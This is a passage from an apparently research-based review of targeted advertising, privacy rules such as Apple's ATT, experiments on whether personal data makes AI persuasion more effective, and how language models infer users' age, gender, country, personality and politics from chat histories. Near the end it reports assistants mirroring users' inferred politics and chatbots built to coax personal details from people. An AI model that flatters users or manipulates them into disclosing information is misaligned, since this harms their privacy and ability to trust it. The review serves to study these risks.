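These results show that the supply of apps held up, but they are weaker evidence of how well the ads worked, because developers can earn less and still keep an app in the store. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) studied revenue directly in *Economic Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework (ATT)*, and Kircher and colleagues cite their estimate as a 20% fall in revenue per impression.

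Google's store is also an imperfect comparison. According to PPC Land, new listings fell by about 9% on Apple's store between 2020 and 2021, from 39,300 to 35,900 a month, and by about 21% on Google's, where the decline began earlier. If something unrelated to ATT was discouraging new Android apps, comparing the two stores makes Apple's look healthier than it was.

### Children's videos on YouTube

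Advertisers could adapt to Apple's rules by using other identifiers or by spending more on people who were still trackable. Neither was possible after targeted ads ended on children's YouTube videos under American children's privacy rules, because no substitute technology was allowed and advertisers could no longer target any child viewers.

Kircher and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kircher and Foerderer that found a considerable decline in the number of children's videos. They argue that research on privacy rules seems to disagree because the supply of free content holds up when advertisers can adapt, as after ATT, and shrinks when they cannot. On this view, a worldwide ban on third-party cookies alone would do little lasting damage to publishers, but a ban on all targeting technologies would do lasting damage.

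Creators of children's videos had few sources of income apart from advertising, while an app developer can charge for downloads or extra features. The same loss of ad revenue would therefore drive out more of the video makers. The decline measures how creators responded to lower income, which depends on what advertisers were willing to pay, but it doesn't show how many fewer toys the untargeted ads sold.

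### Does a recovery mean the data mattered little?

If revenue recovers after a privacy rule, advertisers may have found another way to track people, or they may never have needed the data much. The iPhone evidence mainly supports the first explanation. By May 2021, Google's system was again labelling iPhone ads as eligible for personalisation, and their prices caught up with Android's at about the same time. Kircher and colleagues doubt that Apple's restrictions did much for privacy.

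The Chrome test supports this reading, because publishers lost around 30% of their revenue when users had no cookies and advertisers had little time to find substitutes. If the data had been nearly worthless, prices should have held up from the start. The test is imperfect because part of the fall may have come from advertisers moving money to the 99% of Chrome users outside the groups without cookies.

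The second explanation is partly right. A code that works on only one publisher's sites carries less information than a cookie that follows someone across the web, yet ad prices on iPhones recovered after publishers started using such codes. This fits Laub and colleagues' finding that an ID is worth more than a browsing history, and Shchetkina's finding that a few dozen averages can replace hundreds of thousands of records. A rule could perhaps forbid long histories without hurting advertisers much, but it would also do little to weaken their targeting.

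Revenue can also recover while ads remain less persuasive, since advertisers who keep their budgets still have to spend them somewhere. Online shops that relied on Meta lost sales relative to other shops in the 18 months after ATT, even though the supply of apps rebounded during that period. None of the studies of publishers or apps measured incremental sales over the same months, so their results don't show whether persuasion or ad prices recovered.

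## Does knowing more about a person make a message more convincing?

Most of the losses measured so far came from worse targeting, which showed messages to less suitable people. To measure what tailoring adds, researchers have to keep the audience the same and vary only the message, which is difficult on a platform that picks the audience for every ad.

### Ads matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports on three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisers could not select people by personality, so the researchers inferred it from Likes, the pages and topics a user has endorsed. They used a database of users who had taken a 100-question personality test to find which Likes went with which traits. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted,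 and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers chose ten Likes for each end of a trait and classified each person by a single Like.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Some ads were meant for extraverts and others for introverts, and the researchers showed both kinds to both audiences. The table gives purchases per 100,000 women reached.

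| Audience | Ad for introverts | Ad for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Women who saw an ad that matched their personality bought 1.54 times as often as women who saw one that didn't. There were only 390 purchases among 3.1 million women.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience, a trait that includes liking novelty over the familiar. Matching the ad to the person's level of openness raised the odds of installing the app by 31%, but the gain came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the ad written for the opposite type, though that difference could be due to chance.

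The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were rather introverted as a group. The company's usual ad opened with "Ready? FIRE!", and the researchers' version read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Of the people reached, 0.32% installed the game with the usual ad and 0.37% with the researchers' version.

### The best single ad as the comparison

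The 54% gain in the beauty campaign compares a matching ad with a mismatched one. A retailer with no personality data would not send everybody the wrong ad. It could test both ads and send the better one to everyone, so the data is worth only what it adds to that:

$$V = \sum_g s_g \max_m e(m,g) \;-\; \max_m \sum_g s_g\, e(m,g)$$

Here $s_g$ is the share of people in group $g$, and $e(m,g)$ is the purchase rate in that group after message $m$. The first term uses the best message for each group, and the second uses the single message that does best overall. If the same message is best for every group, $V$ is zero, even if some groups respond far more strongly than others.

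Suppose half of the beauty retailer's audience is introverted. Showing each woman the ad matched to her personality would give 15.1 purchases per 100,000, and showing everyone the ad for introverts would give 13.6, so the personality data would add 11%, not 54%. For the crossword app, the ad written for people low in openness also did better with people high in openness. Showing it to everyone would give an installation rate of 0.75%, compared with 0.72% for matching, so the personality data adds nothing.

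These calculations slightly overstate how well the single ad performs, because the ad was chosen after the results were known. But a company could find its best ad with a small test campaign, without personality data.

### Who Facebook chose to see each ad

Even the 54% may not come from the match. As *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains, platforms show different ads to different users based on what the ads contain, so comparing two ads also means comparing two groups of people. Among the introverted women, Facebook decided who saw the party-themed ad and who saw the quiet one. If the party ad went to women who were younger or had less money to spend, they would have bought less whichever ad they saw.

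The result held when Matz and colleagues adjusted for age, but they could not adjust for everything else Facebook knew. Matching ads also got no more clicks than mismatched ones in this campaign, which is odd because an ad has to appeal to women before they reach the shop. But they might have clicked out of curiosity and bought only if the ad suited them.

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), measured how much wording alone changes who sees an ad. They used three large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write ads for a *Guardian* travel article, then let Meta show the ads to any user in the United Kingdom. A picture with no text reached an audience that was 62.7% male. Adding text in a style meant for women cut that to 54.4%. One ad written for young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. Two of the three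 ads written for people over 55 instead cut that group's share from 14% to 8%.

Shifts of this size would not easily explain the beauty campaign. If an ad's wording replaced 8% of an ordinary audience with other people, those people would have to buy at nearly eight times the average rate to raise purchases by 54%. But Facebook sorts people on much more than age and gender, and when one woman in 8,000 buys, a small group of keen shoppers can make a large difference. The experiments therefore show that the ad and Facebook's choice of audience together sold more with matched ads, but not how much of the gain came from the wording.

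### Tailored ads written by language models

El Fraihi and colleagues also tested whether tailored text made people more likely to respond. They ran separate campaigns for women, men, young adults and older adults. Each campaign compared a picture with no text, a general ad and three tailored ones. One tailored ad changed the tone, one introduced a theme such as nostalgia, and one stressed the parts of the article the group would probably like.

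None of the three methods significantly raised the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on the ad. Tailoring the tone lowered engagement among older adults to 14%, from 19% for the general ad. Among women, the tailored tone did better than the general ad (27% against 21%), but the picture with no text got 26%.

Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so chance alone could produce gaps of four or five points, and the test would have missed a modest gain. In all four groups, the best tailored ad did cost 7% to 23% less per interaction than the general one, although choosing the best of three tailored ads favors tailoring.

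The researchers then showed the same ads to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often picked the general ad as the most appealing, though it had done no better on Meta. Older adults thought their peers would like the ad with the tailored tone, but that ad had lowered their own group's engagement. If surveys predict behaviour this badly, experiments that only ask people to rate ads are weak evidence that tailoring works.

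### Political messages with and without data

Politics is a useful test of tailoring because researchers can choose which message each person sees, without a platform choosing the audience. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested American policy ads and used machine learning to predict which ad would work best on which people. Microtargeting means using personal data to choose messages for narrow groups. In the first of their two studies, it beat the other strategies by 70% or more on average, although the advantage appeared mainly on one of two policy issues. Using more than one personal attribute brought no further gain, so a campaign with only one useful attribute would have persuaded just as many people.

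In that experiment, the data helped choose among existing ads, but a language model can write a new message for each person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested political messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Some participants received a message tailored to their true political and demographic attributes, others received one tailored to false attributes, and a third group received the best message GPT-4 could write without any personal data. All three kinds of message were persuasive compared with a control group, but the accurately tailored ones were no more persuasive than the best general message.

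Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached the same result with a different design. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
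- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions and let people find their own reasons to change

Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message did no better than the general one, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could have detected differences of more than about 1.5 points, so tailoring might have added a point without their detecting it.

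The full texts of GPT-4's tailored and general messages differed in wording and presentation. But when the researchers reduced each message to a one-sentence summary of its main argument, the summaries overlapped almost completely. GPT-4 used the personal data to present much the same arguments differently, which may be why the data had so little effect.

### Where tailored messages did better

The case for tailoring is stronger in consumer advertising. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 for ads and political appeals, each aimed at a single psychological trait. The prompts were as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic." Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, 30 of the 33 effects tested favoured the message that matched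 the reader's trait, and 20 were statistically significant.

Many of those effects reflect people's taste in ads rather than persuasion. In the early studies, people compared an ad for extraverts with one for introverts and said which worked better on them. An extravert who prefers the extravert's ad has not necessarily become keener on the phone it advertises. When each person saw only one ad, those whose ad matched their personality still rated it as more effective, but were not willing to pay significantly more for the iPhone or donate significantly more to a politician.

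Only the last study compared tailored ads with general ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote ads tailored to each person's most unusual trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the tailored ad first were willing to pay $117 more than people who saw a general ad first, though the 95% interval was wide, from roughly $5 to $230. For Nike sneakers, the difference was $5 and not statistically significant.

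The product may explain the gap. An ad for a trip can emphasize nightlife to an extravert and museums to a curious person, while an ad for sneakers has fewer features to tailor. Matz and colleagues add that people may weigh a match more carefully when the product is expensive.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people also rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. The effect was small: in a simulation, matching persuaded about 2,490 more people for every 100,000 who saw an ad. That would matter to a campaign in a close election if the ratings translated into votes, which the experiments did not test.

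Telling people that a message is tailored to them does little to weaken its effect. In Matz and colleagues' ChatGPT studies, the matching effect was about the same when participants knew that an AI system had written the ads for particular personalities. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political ads in three studies and also found that tailored ads kept their advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). Where tailoring works, then, requiring disclosure is a poor substitute for restricting the data.

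### The debate experiment

The most widely cited evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans for online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debate went as follows:

1. The participant gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
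2. The researchers randomly assigned them an opponent, either another person or GPT-4, and a side to argue. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's details.
3. The participant rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.
4. The two sides made opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions, which took about ten minutes.
5. The participant rated the proposition again.

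When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in a debate between two people who had no such details. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people had reached a given level of agreement after debating a person, the odds would be 0.43. An 81.2% increase would raise them to 0.78, or about 44% of people.

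Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the same result expressed as a probability, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644.

The 81.2% is not the effect of the data, because it also includes the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over human opponents, which was not statistically significant. The contribution of the data is the ratio of the two results:

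$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49$$

Personal data raised GPT-4's odds of success by about 49%. The P-value was 0.04, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 117%. Human opponents who received the same details did slightly worse than those who didn't, but the difference could be chance, and they had only a few minutes to read and use the details.

The result is hard to apply elsewhere because participants had to argue for an assigned side, whatever they believed. In most conditions they ended up closer to that side than they had started. The exception was when they debated GPT-4 and it had their personal data, so part of its advantage may have been that it stopped people from convincing themselves of the side they were arguing.

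GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered a great deal. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between the arguments GPT-4 wrote with the data and those it wrote without, and they suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. That would be the reverse of what Argyle and colleagues saw, where the wording changed and the arguments stayed the same. Nobody has tested whether this difference explains why one experiment found an effect and the other didn't.

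### Conversations with 76,977 people

A much larger set of experiments measured the effect of personal data precisely enough to compare it with other ways of making a chatbot persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults recruited between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. Most then talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and rated the position again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

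The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

1. They added the person's first rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
2. They trained models on past persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the explanation and nine further facts. The facts were age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the person.
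3. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At each turn it chose among 12 or 20 possible replies, and in half of the conversations it could use the personal data to do so.

Across all three methods, the data added 0.43 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method in any of the experiments added more than one point. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points without the data, so the data increased the effect by about 5%.

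| Change to the chatbot | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personal data, average of three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Conversation in place of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation in place of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

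Persuasiveness rose with computing power across models of very different sizes, but not reliably among those that companies had already trained heavily. The reward model also helped the heavily trained models less, adding 0.63 points. Training models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

Instructions to adapt to the listener did not help either. Moral reframing, one of the eight strategies the researchers tested, presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values. It did significantly worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the listener's views at length.

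### Facts, accuracy and lasting change

Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, raising the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and found that strategies that produced more of them were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Using everything the researchers knew about a person had about the same effect as adding one and a half claims.

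The evidence that the instructions increased persuasion is stronger than the evidence that facts did. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies, but a strategy that produces more facts may also differ in tone or confidence. Across strategies, the correlation between facts and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion.

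More claims also meant more false ones. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share from 78% to 62%. The reward model that made open-source models more persuasive also lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points. The errors do not seem to have made the messages more persuasive. One model that was told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

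The researchers used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personal data. The best 500 conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22 checkable claims each, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conversations.

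A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues did not report whether the effects of tailored conversations lasted longer than those of others. They also paid participants, and it is unclear how many people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot without being paid.

Their finding that conversation is 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message contradicts Argyle and colleagues, who found no such advantage. The earlier experiments used older models and conversations that lasted a few minutes at most. A chatbot that talks for longer can present more facts. It can also learn about the person from their answers, which would make data supplied in advance less valuable.

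Advertising research shows a similar contrast between general persuasion and tailoring. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads by language models with ads by human experts. When both wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, participants chose the AI ads 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. When both used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, participants chose the AI ads 59.1% of the time. The study did not compare tailored ads with general ones, and the second experiment also included images. The contrast is therefore only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a language model's advantage lies in writing a good message for everybody.

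### Why the experiments disagree

Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, describe the evidence on political microtargeting as mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared tailored messages with. Tailoring looks most effective when compared with a mismatched message, as in the first Facebook campaign, and least effective when compared with a carefully written general message. The general ad for Rome came from a one-line request to an older version of ChatGPT and left plenty of room for improvement. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailored conversations with untailored ones that already moved people by more than eight points.

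Data about a trait is useful only when people who differ in that trait respond best to different messages. That is plausible for holidays, where tastes vary, but less so for policy arguments, where most people seem to respond to the same evidence. Argyle and colleagues found that the four approaches differed little in their effects whether people began on the left or the right. The outcome measured also matters. Tailoring affected how people rated ads more reliably than what they were willing to pay, and Meta users' behaviour often differed from what similar people said in a survey.

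A small study can report a large gain because only large gains reach statistical significance in a small sample. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 had personal data on 150 of its opponents and none on the other 150. With groups that small, the measured gain in the odds had to be about 46% to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 10%, the experiment would usually have found no significant gain, and any it did find would have been several times too large. Argyle and colleagues would have needed about 12 times as many participants to detect a gain of 0.43 points.

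The estimate of 0.43 points is therefore most reliable for political conversations, but it may be too low for short messages. A chatbot with nine minutes can use many arguments, and some will suit the listener even if the chatbot knows nothing about that person. An advertiser with one sentence has to guess which argument will work, and personal data can improve the guess.

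## What can a language model infer about a person from conversation?

In tests of tailored chatbots, researchers collected people's personal details in a survey and passed them to the model. A chatbot in ordinary use may not need a survey, because people reveal a good deal about themselves in what they type. Trait inference means deducing attributes a person has not stated, such as age, gender, personality or politics.

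### Clues in a single message

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "Can you suggest a colourful cake for a leaving do? I'm on nights on the ward until Thursday, so it has to keep." The writer doesn't state their gender, country or job title, but the topic (baking), the wording ("leaving do"), the spelling ("colourful") and the context (night shifts on a ward) each make some guesses about these more likely.

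For any one clue, the change in the odds is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{man})}$$

The following figures are invented. If half of the chatbot's users are women, the odds that a woman wrote the message start at 1 to 1. If women ask about baking twice as often as men, the topic raises the odds to 2 to 1. If women also mention working on a ward three times as often, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The spelling doesn't change these odds, because British men and women spell alike, but it is strong evidence of which country the writer is from. If one user in five is British and the rest are American, the odds that the writer is British start at 1 to 4. If British users write "colourful" 20 times as often as Americans, the spelling raises those odds to 5 to 1.

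Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent within each group. "Leaving do" adds less than it seems to, because some of the people in America who write "colourful" are British expatriates, who also say "leaving do".

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text which topics and phrases tend to go with which people, including any stereotypes in that text. It uses these associations rather than working through this arithmetic clue by clue. In the invented example, one in seven such messages comes from a man, so a model that always picked the more likely gender would be wrong about all of those men.

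Weak clues add up over a long conversation history. If ten independent clues each multiply the odds that a guess is right by 1.5, together they multiply the odds by about 58, which raises confidence from 50% to 98%.

### The first large test

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time and a correct answer among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. It got sex right in 98% of cases, location in 86% and income in 63%. In an example the researchers wrote to resemble the real comments, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

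The researchers read the Reddit profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, and wrote down what they could work out about each person. They didn't ask the users whether the guesses were true. The main test used only the 1,066 labels the researchers were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible ones (520 people with eight attributes each). The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about attributes those readers could identify. We can learn little from it about the other three quarters.

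The saving in labour is harder to dispute. The models did the work 240 times faster than human readers, at about a hundredth of the cost.

### ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people

A better test needs people's own answers about themselves. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, and had each donor's age, gender and country on record.

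A language model flagged personal information about the user in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Work and education made up 25% of the flagged messages, lifestyle and habits 19%, and mood or personality 12%. Only 1.5% mentioned age and 0.3% gender. The typical user first disclosed something within the first 14% of their history. The 34.5% is probably too high, because the model was instructed to assume that whatever people ask about concerns them. A question about a friend's rash could therefore count as information about the user's own health.

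Zaman and Garimella then removed messages in which people described themselves, such as "As a single mother", and kept the 1,057 users who still had enough messages. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, to predict each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of people the model labelled as women who really were women, and recall is the share of the women that it found. F1 is

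$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For women, precision was 0.76 and recall 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6 out of a possible 1. The table reports the average F1 across all groups, weighted by group size.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
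| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was far better than the conventional classifier at identifying country, but hardly better at identifying age. Unlike the classifier, it needed no training on labelled examples. Anyone can run such a model, and newer ones would probably infer more about a person.

The country score of 0.86 needs the most caution. Zaman and Garimella's introduction describes software that stripped names and places from the messages, but according to their methods section, they used it only to count disclosures. If place names stayed in, some of the score comes from people who asked about restaurants in their own city. Many Brazilians also wrote in Portuguese, which is nearly enough to identify their country.

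The model could infer gender and country from a small part of a user's message history. For the typical user whom it got right, the guess was correct within the first 5% of the messages and stayed correct. For age, this typically took 70% of the messages.

### Whom the model got wrong

The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the 360 women, 165 of whom it labelled as men. The precision and recall figures imply that about 15 women got no usable label. It did not put any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. It correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indian users, 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases.

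Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: people who discuss technical topics are men, technically skilled people are Westerners, people fluent in English are Americans, and people with modern interests are young. For example, the model placed one user over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in a younger age bracket. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its guess, but the errors are consistent with these assumptions.

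The volunteers were younger, more at ease with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. Zaman and Garimella think this may have made them easier to profile. But it could equally have made the Nigerians and Pakistanis harder to profile, since fluent English was one of the things that misled the model.

### Chat logs against search and viewing histories

Of the Indian volunteers, 212 also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories, so Zaman and Garimella could run the same test on four types of data from the same people.

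| Attribute | YouTube viewing | YouTube searches | Google Search | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Age bracket | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Religion | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Income | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best predictions of age, education and voting, while search histories gave the best predictions of gender, religion and income. A search for temple opening times points to a person's religion more directly than a long conversation about work does. The gender scores look high partly because 174 of the 212 people were men, so guessing "man" for everyone would have scored 0.74. With only 38 women in the sample, the gap between 0.88 for ChatGPT histories and 0.90 for searches is too small to show that searches predict gender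 better.

Advertisers have spent two decades building systems around search and viewing data. Judging by this small sample, a company that runs a chatbot collects first-party data that is about as revealing.

### How much text it takes

One conversation reveals much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.6 about 7,500 real conversations, one at a time, and asked it to pick each user's gender, age group, ethnicity and four other attributes. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of the seven, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On education it did far worse (33.0 against 59.7). It too often predicted that users were male, young or native English speakers.

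The amount of text probably accounts for most of the difference from Zaman and Garimella's results. Their donors averaged roughly a thousand messages each, so even 5% of a history was around 50 messages. Neplenbroek and colleagues also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save computing power, so it may be able to do better than 58.6.

Studies of political views also show that models infer more accurately from more text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether writers on Reddit and Debate.org were Republicans or Democrats. The writers were split evenly between the parties, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.61 when it judged each Reddit user from comments in a single non-political forum. The score rose to 0.80 when Lee and colleagues combined the model's guesses across each user's non-political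 forums, counting only those it was most confident about.

On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed a person's party almost as well (0.74) as arguments about politics (0.75), while arguments about sport, music and fashion revealed less. Some of the words that best indicated party were cultural, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". These scores would probably be lower for the general public, because the Reddit users' comments had won approval in a strongly partisan forum.

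A chatbot that starts afresh each time can infer much less about a person than one with memory, a stored record of earlier conversations that it uses in later ones.

### Personality

Personality is harder to infer than country or gender, and the results depend heavily on what people were talking about. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small text classifier to sort each person into one of three levels of a trait. For extraversion, the classifier beat the baseline by 44% on conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was a one-in-three guess, it was right about 48% of the time. In a news report, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) gives the best accuracy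 as 61% and adds that longer histories helped and that conscientiousness was the hardest trait to detect.

Other studies report the correlation between the model's estimate and the person's own questionnaire, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

| Study | Conversation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) | Chatbot asks about each trait | 0.38 to 0.58 |
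| *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) | Chatbot steers towards relevant subjects | 0.44 on average |
| The same | More natural conversation | 0.22 on average |
| *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) | 555 interviews | Close to zero |

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people (0.44 squared), and 0.22 for about a twentieth. The interview study found weaker results than the others partly because it predicted answers to single questions, which are noisier than a score for a whole trait. For "is reserved", the best model reached a correlation of 0.05. Still, people rarely show how outgoing they are when talking about something else, so a model has little evidence unless it brings up the subject itself.

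### What a model's internal state shows

Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes as it reads. If the probe can tell men from women, the numbers contain information about gender. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes to detect the user's age, gender, education and social class from the numbers a version of Meta's Llama 2 computed as it read thousands of artificial conversations.

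A successful probe is weaker evidence than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with what the words alone would predict. Suppose that a count of the words in a conversation identifies the user's gender 87% of the time, the full text allows 95% at best, and the probe reaches 90%. The probe has then recovered only

$$\frac{90 - 87}{95 - 87} \approx 38\%$$

of what a model could add to the word count. Garg found that wording alone predicted users' demographics almost as well as the probes did. The probes may therefore be detecting the conversation's vocabulary, and don't establish that the model has formed an estimate of the person.

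Such cues can still change what a model assumes about a user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied stereotyped cues, such as a liking for beer, stereotypically linked to men, or for trips to the mall, linked to teenagers.

A model can also treat people differently without working out who they are. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes detected gender-associated wording with an accuracy above 97%, but identified the gender of the name signed at the end of a message at most 72% of the time. Only the wording changed the model's answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of a conversation predicted a model's salary advice better than the user's demographic group did. They added a final question to real conversations, asking what salary to request. The suggested salary differed by as much as $20,000 between conversations, while the averages for the most distinct demographic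 groups differed by at most $571.

Probes can also track a persuasion attempt during a conversation. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to estimate, after each turn, whether someone was being persuaded and how agreeable or neurotic they seemed. In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the persuasion probe worked best about halfway through, and it incorrectly classified a cheerful goodbye as successful persuasion. The agreeableness estimate dropped sharply when someone asked a clarifying question. This suggests that it followed the tone of the last message more than any lasting trait, though tone might be more useful to a persuader.

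### When the chatbot's estimate of politics changes its answers

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether six commercial assistants act on what they infer about users. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users let their politics show in small talk, asked a question and pressed for an answer. At the end they asked the assistant to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10. The assistants could infer a user's general ideology, and all six adjusted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user, Gemma refused everyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives.

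Grok also adapted its position on gun control to users who had said nothing about guns. This is the clearest evidence here of an assistant acting on an inferred view. The scripted users had expressed opinions on related matters, though, so the inference was easier than guessing someone's politics from an unrelated conversation. Timoneda did not test whether such adaptation makes an assistant more persuasive.

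### Chatbots that ask for more

A chatbot can also get people to disclose what it cannot infer. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to ordinary chatbots or to chatbots designed to collect personal details. More than 90% of those who talked to the collecting chatbots disclosed something, compared with 24% of people who saw a voluntary form. More than 80% responded to every request, compared with 6% for the form. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports an increase of up to 12.5 times over the ordinary chatbots, which collected very little because they rarely asked for anything.

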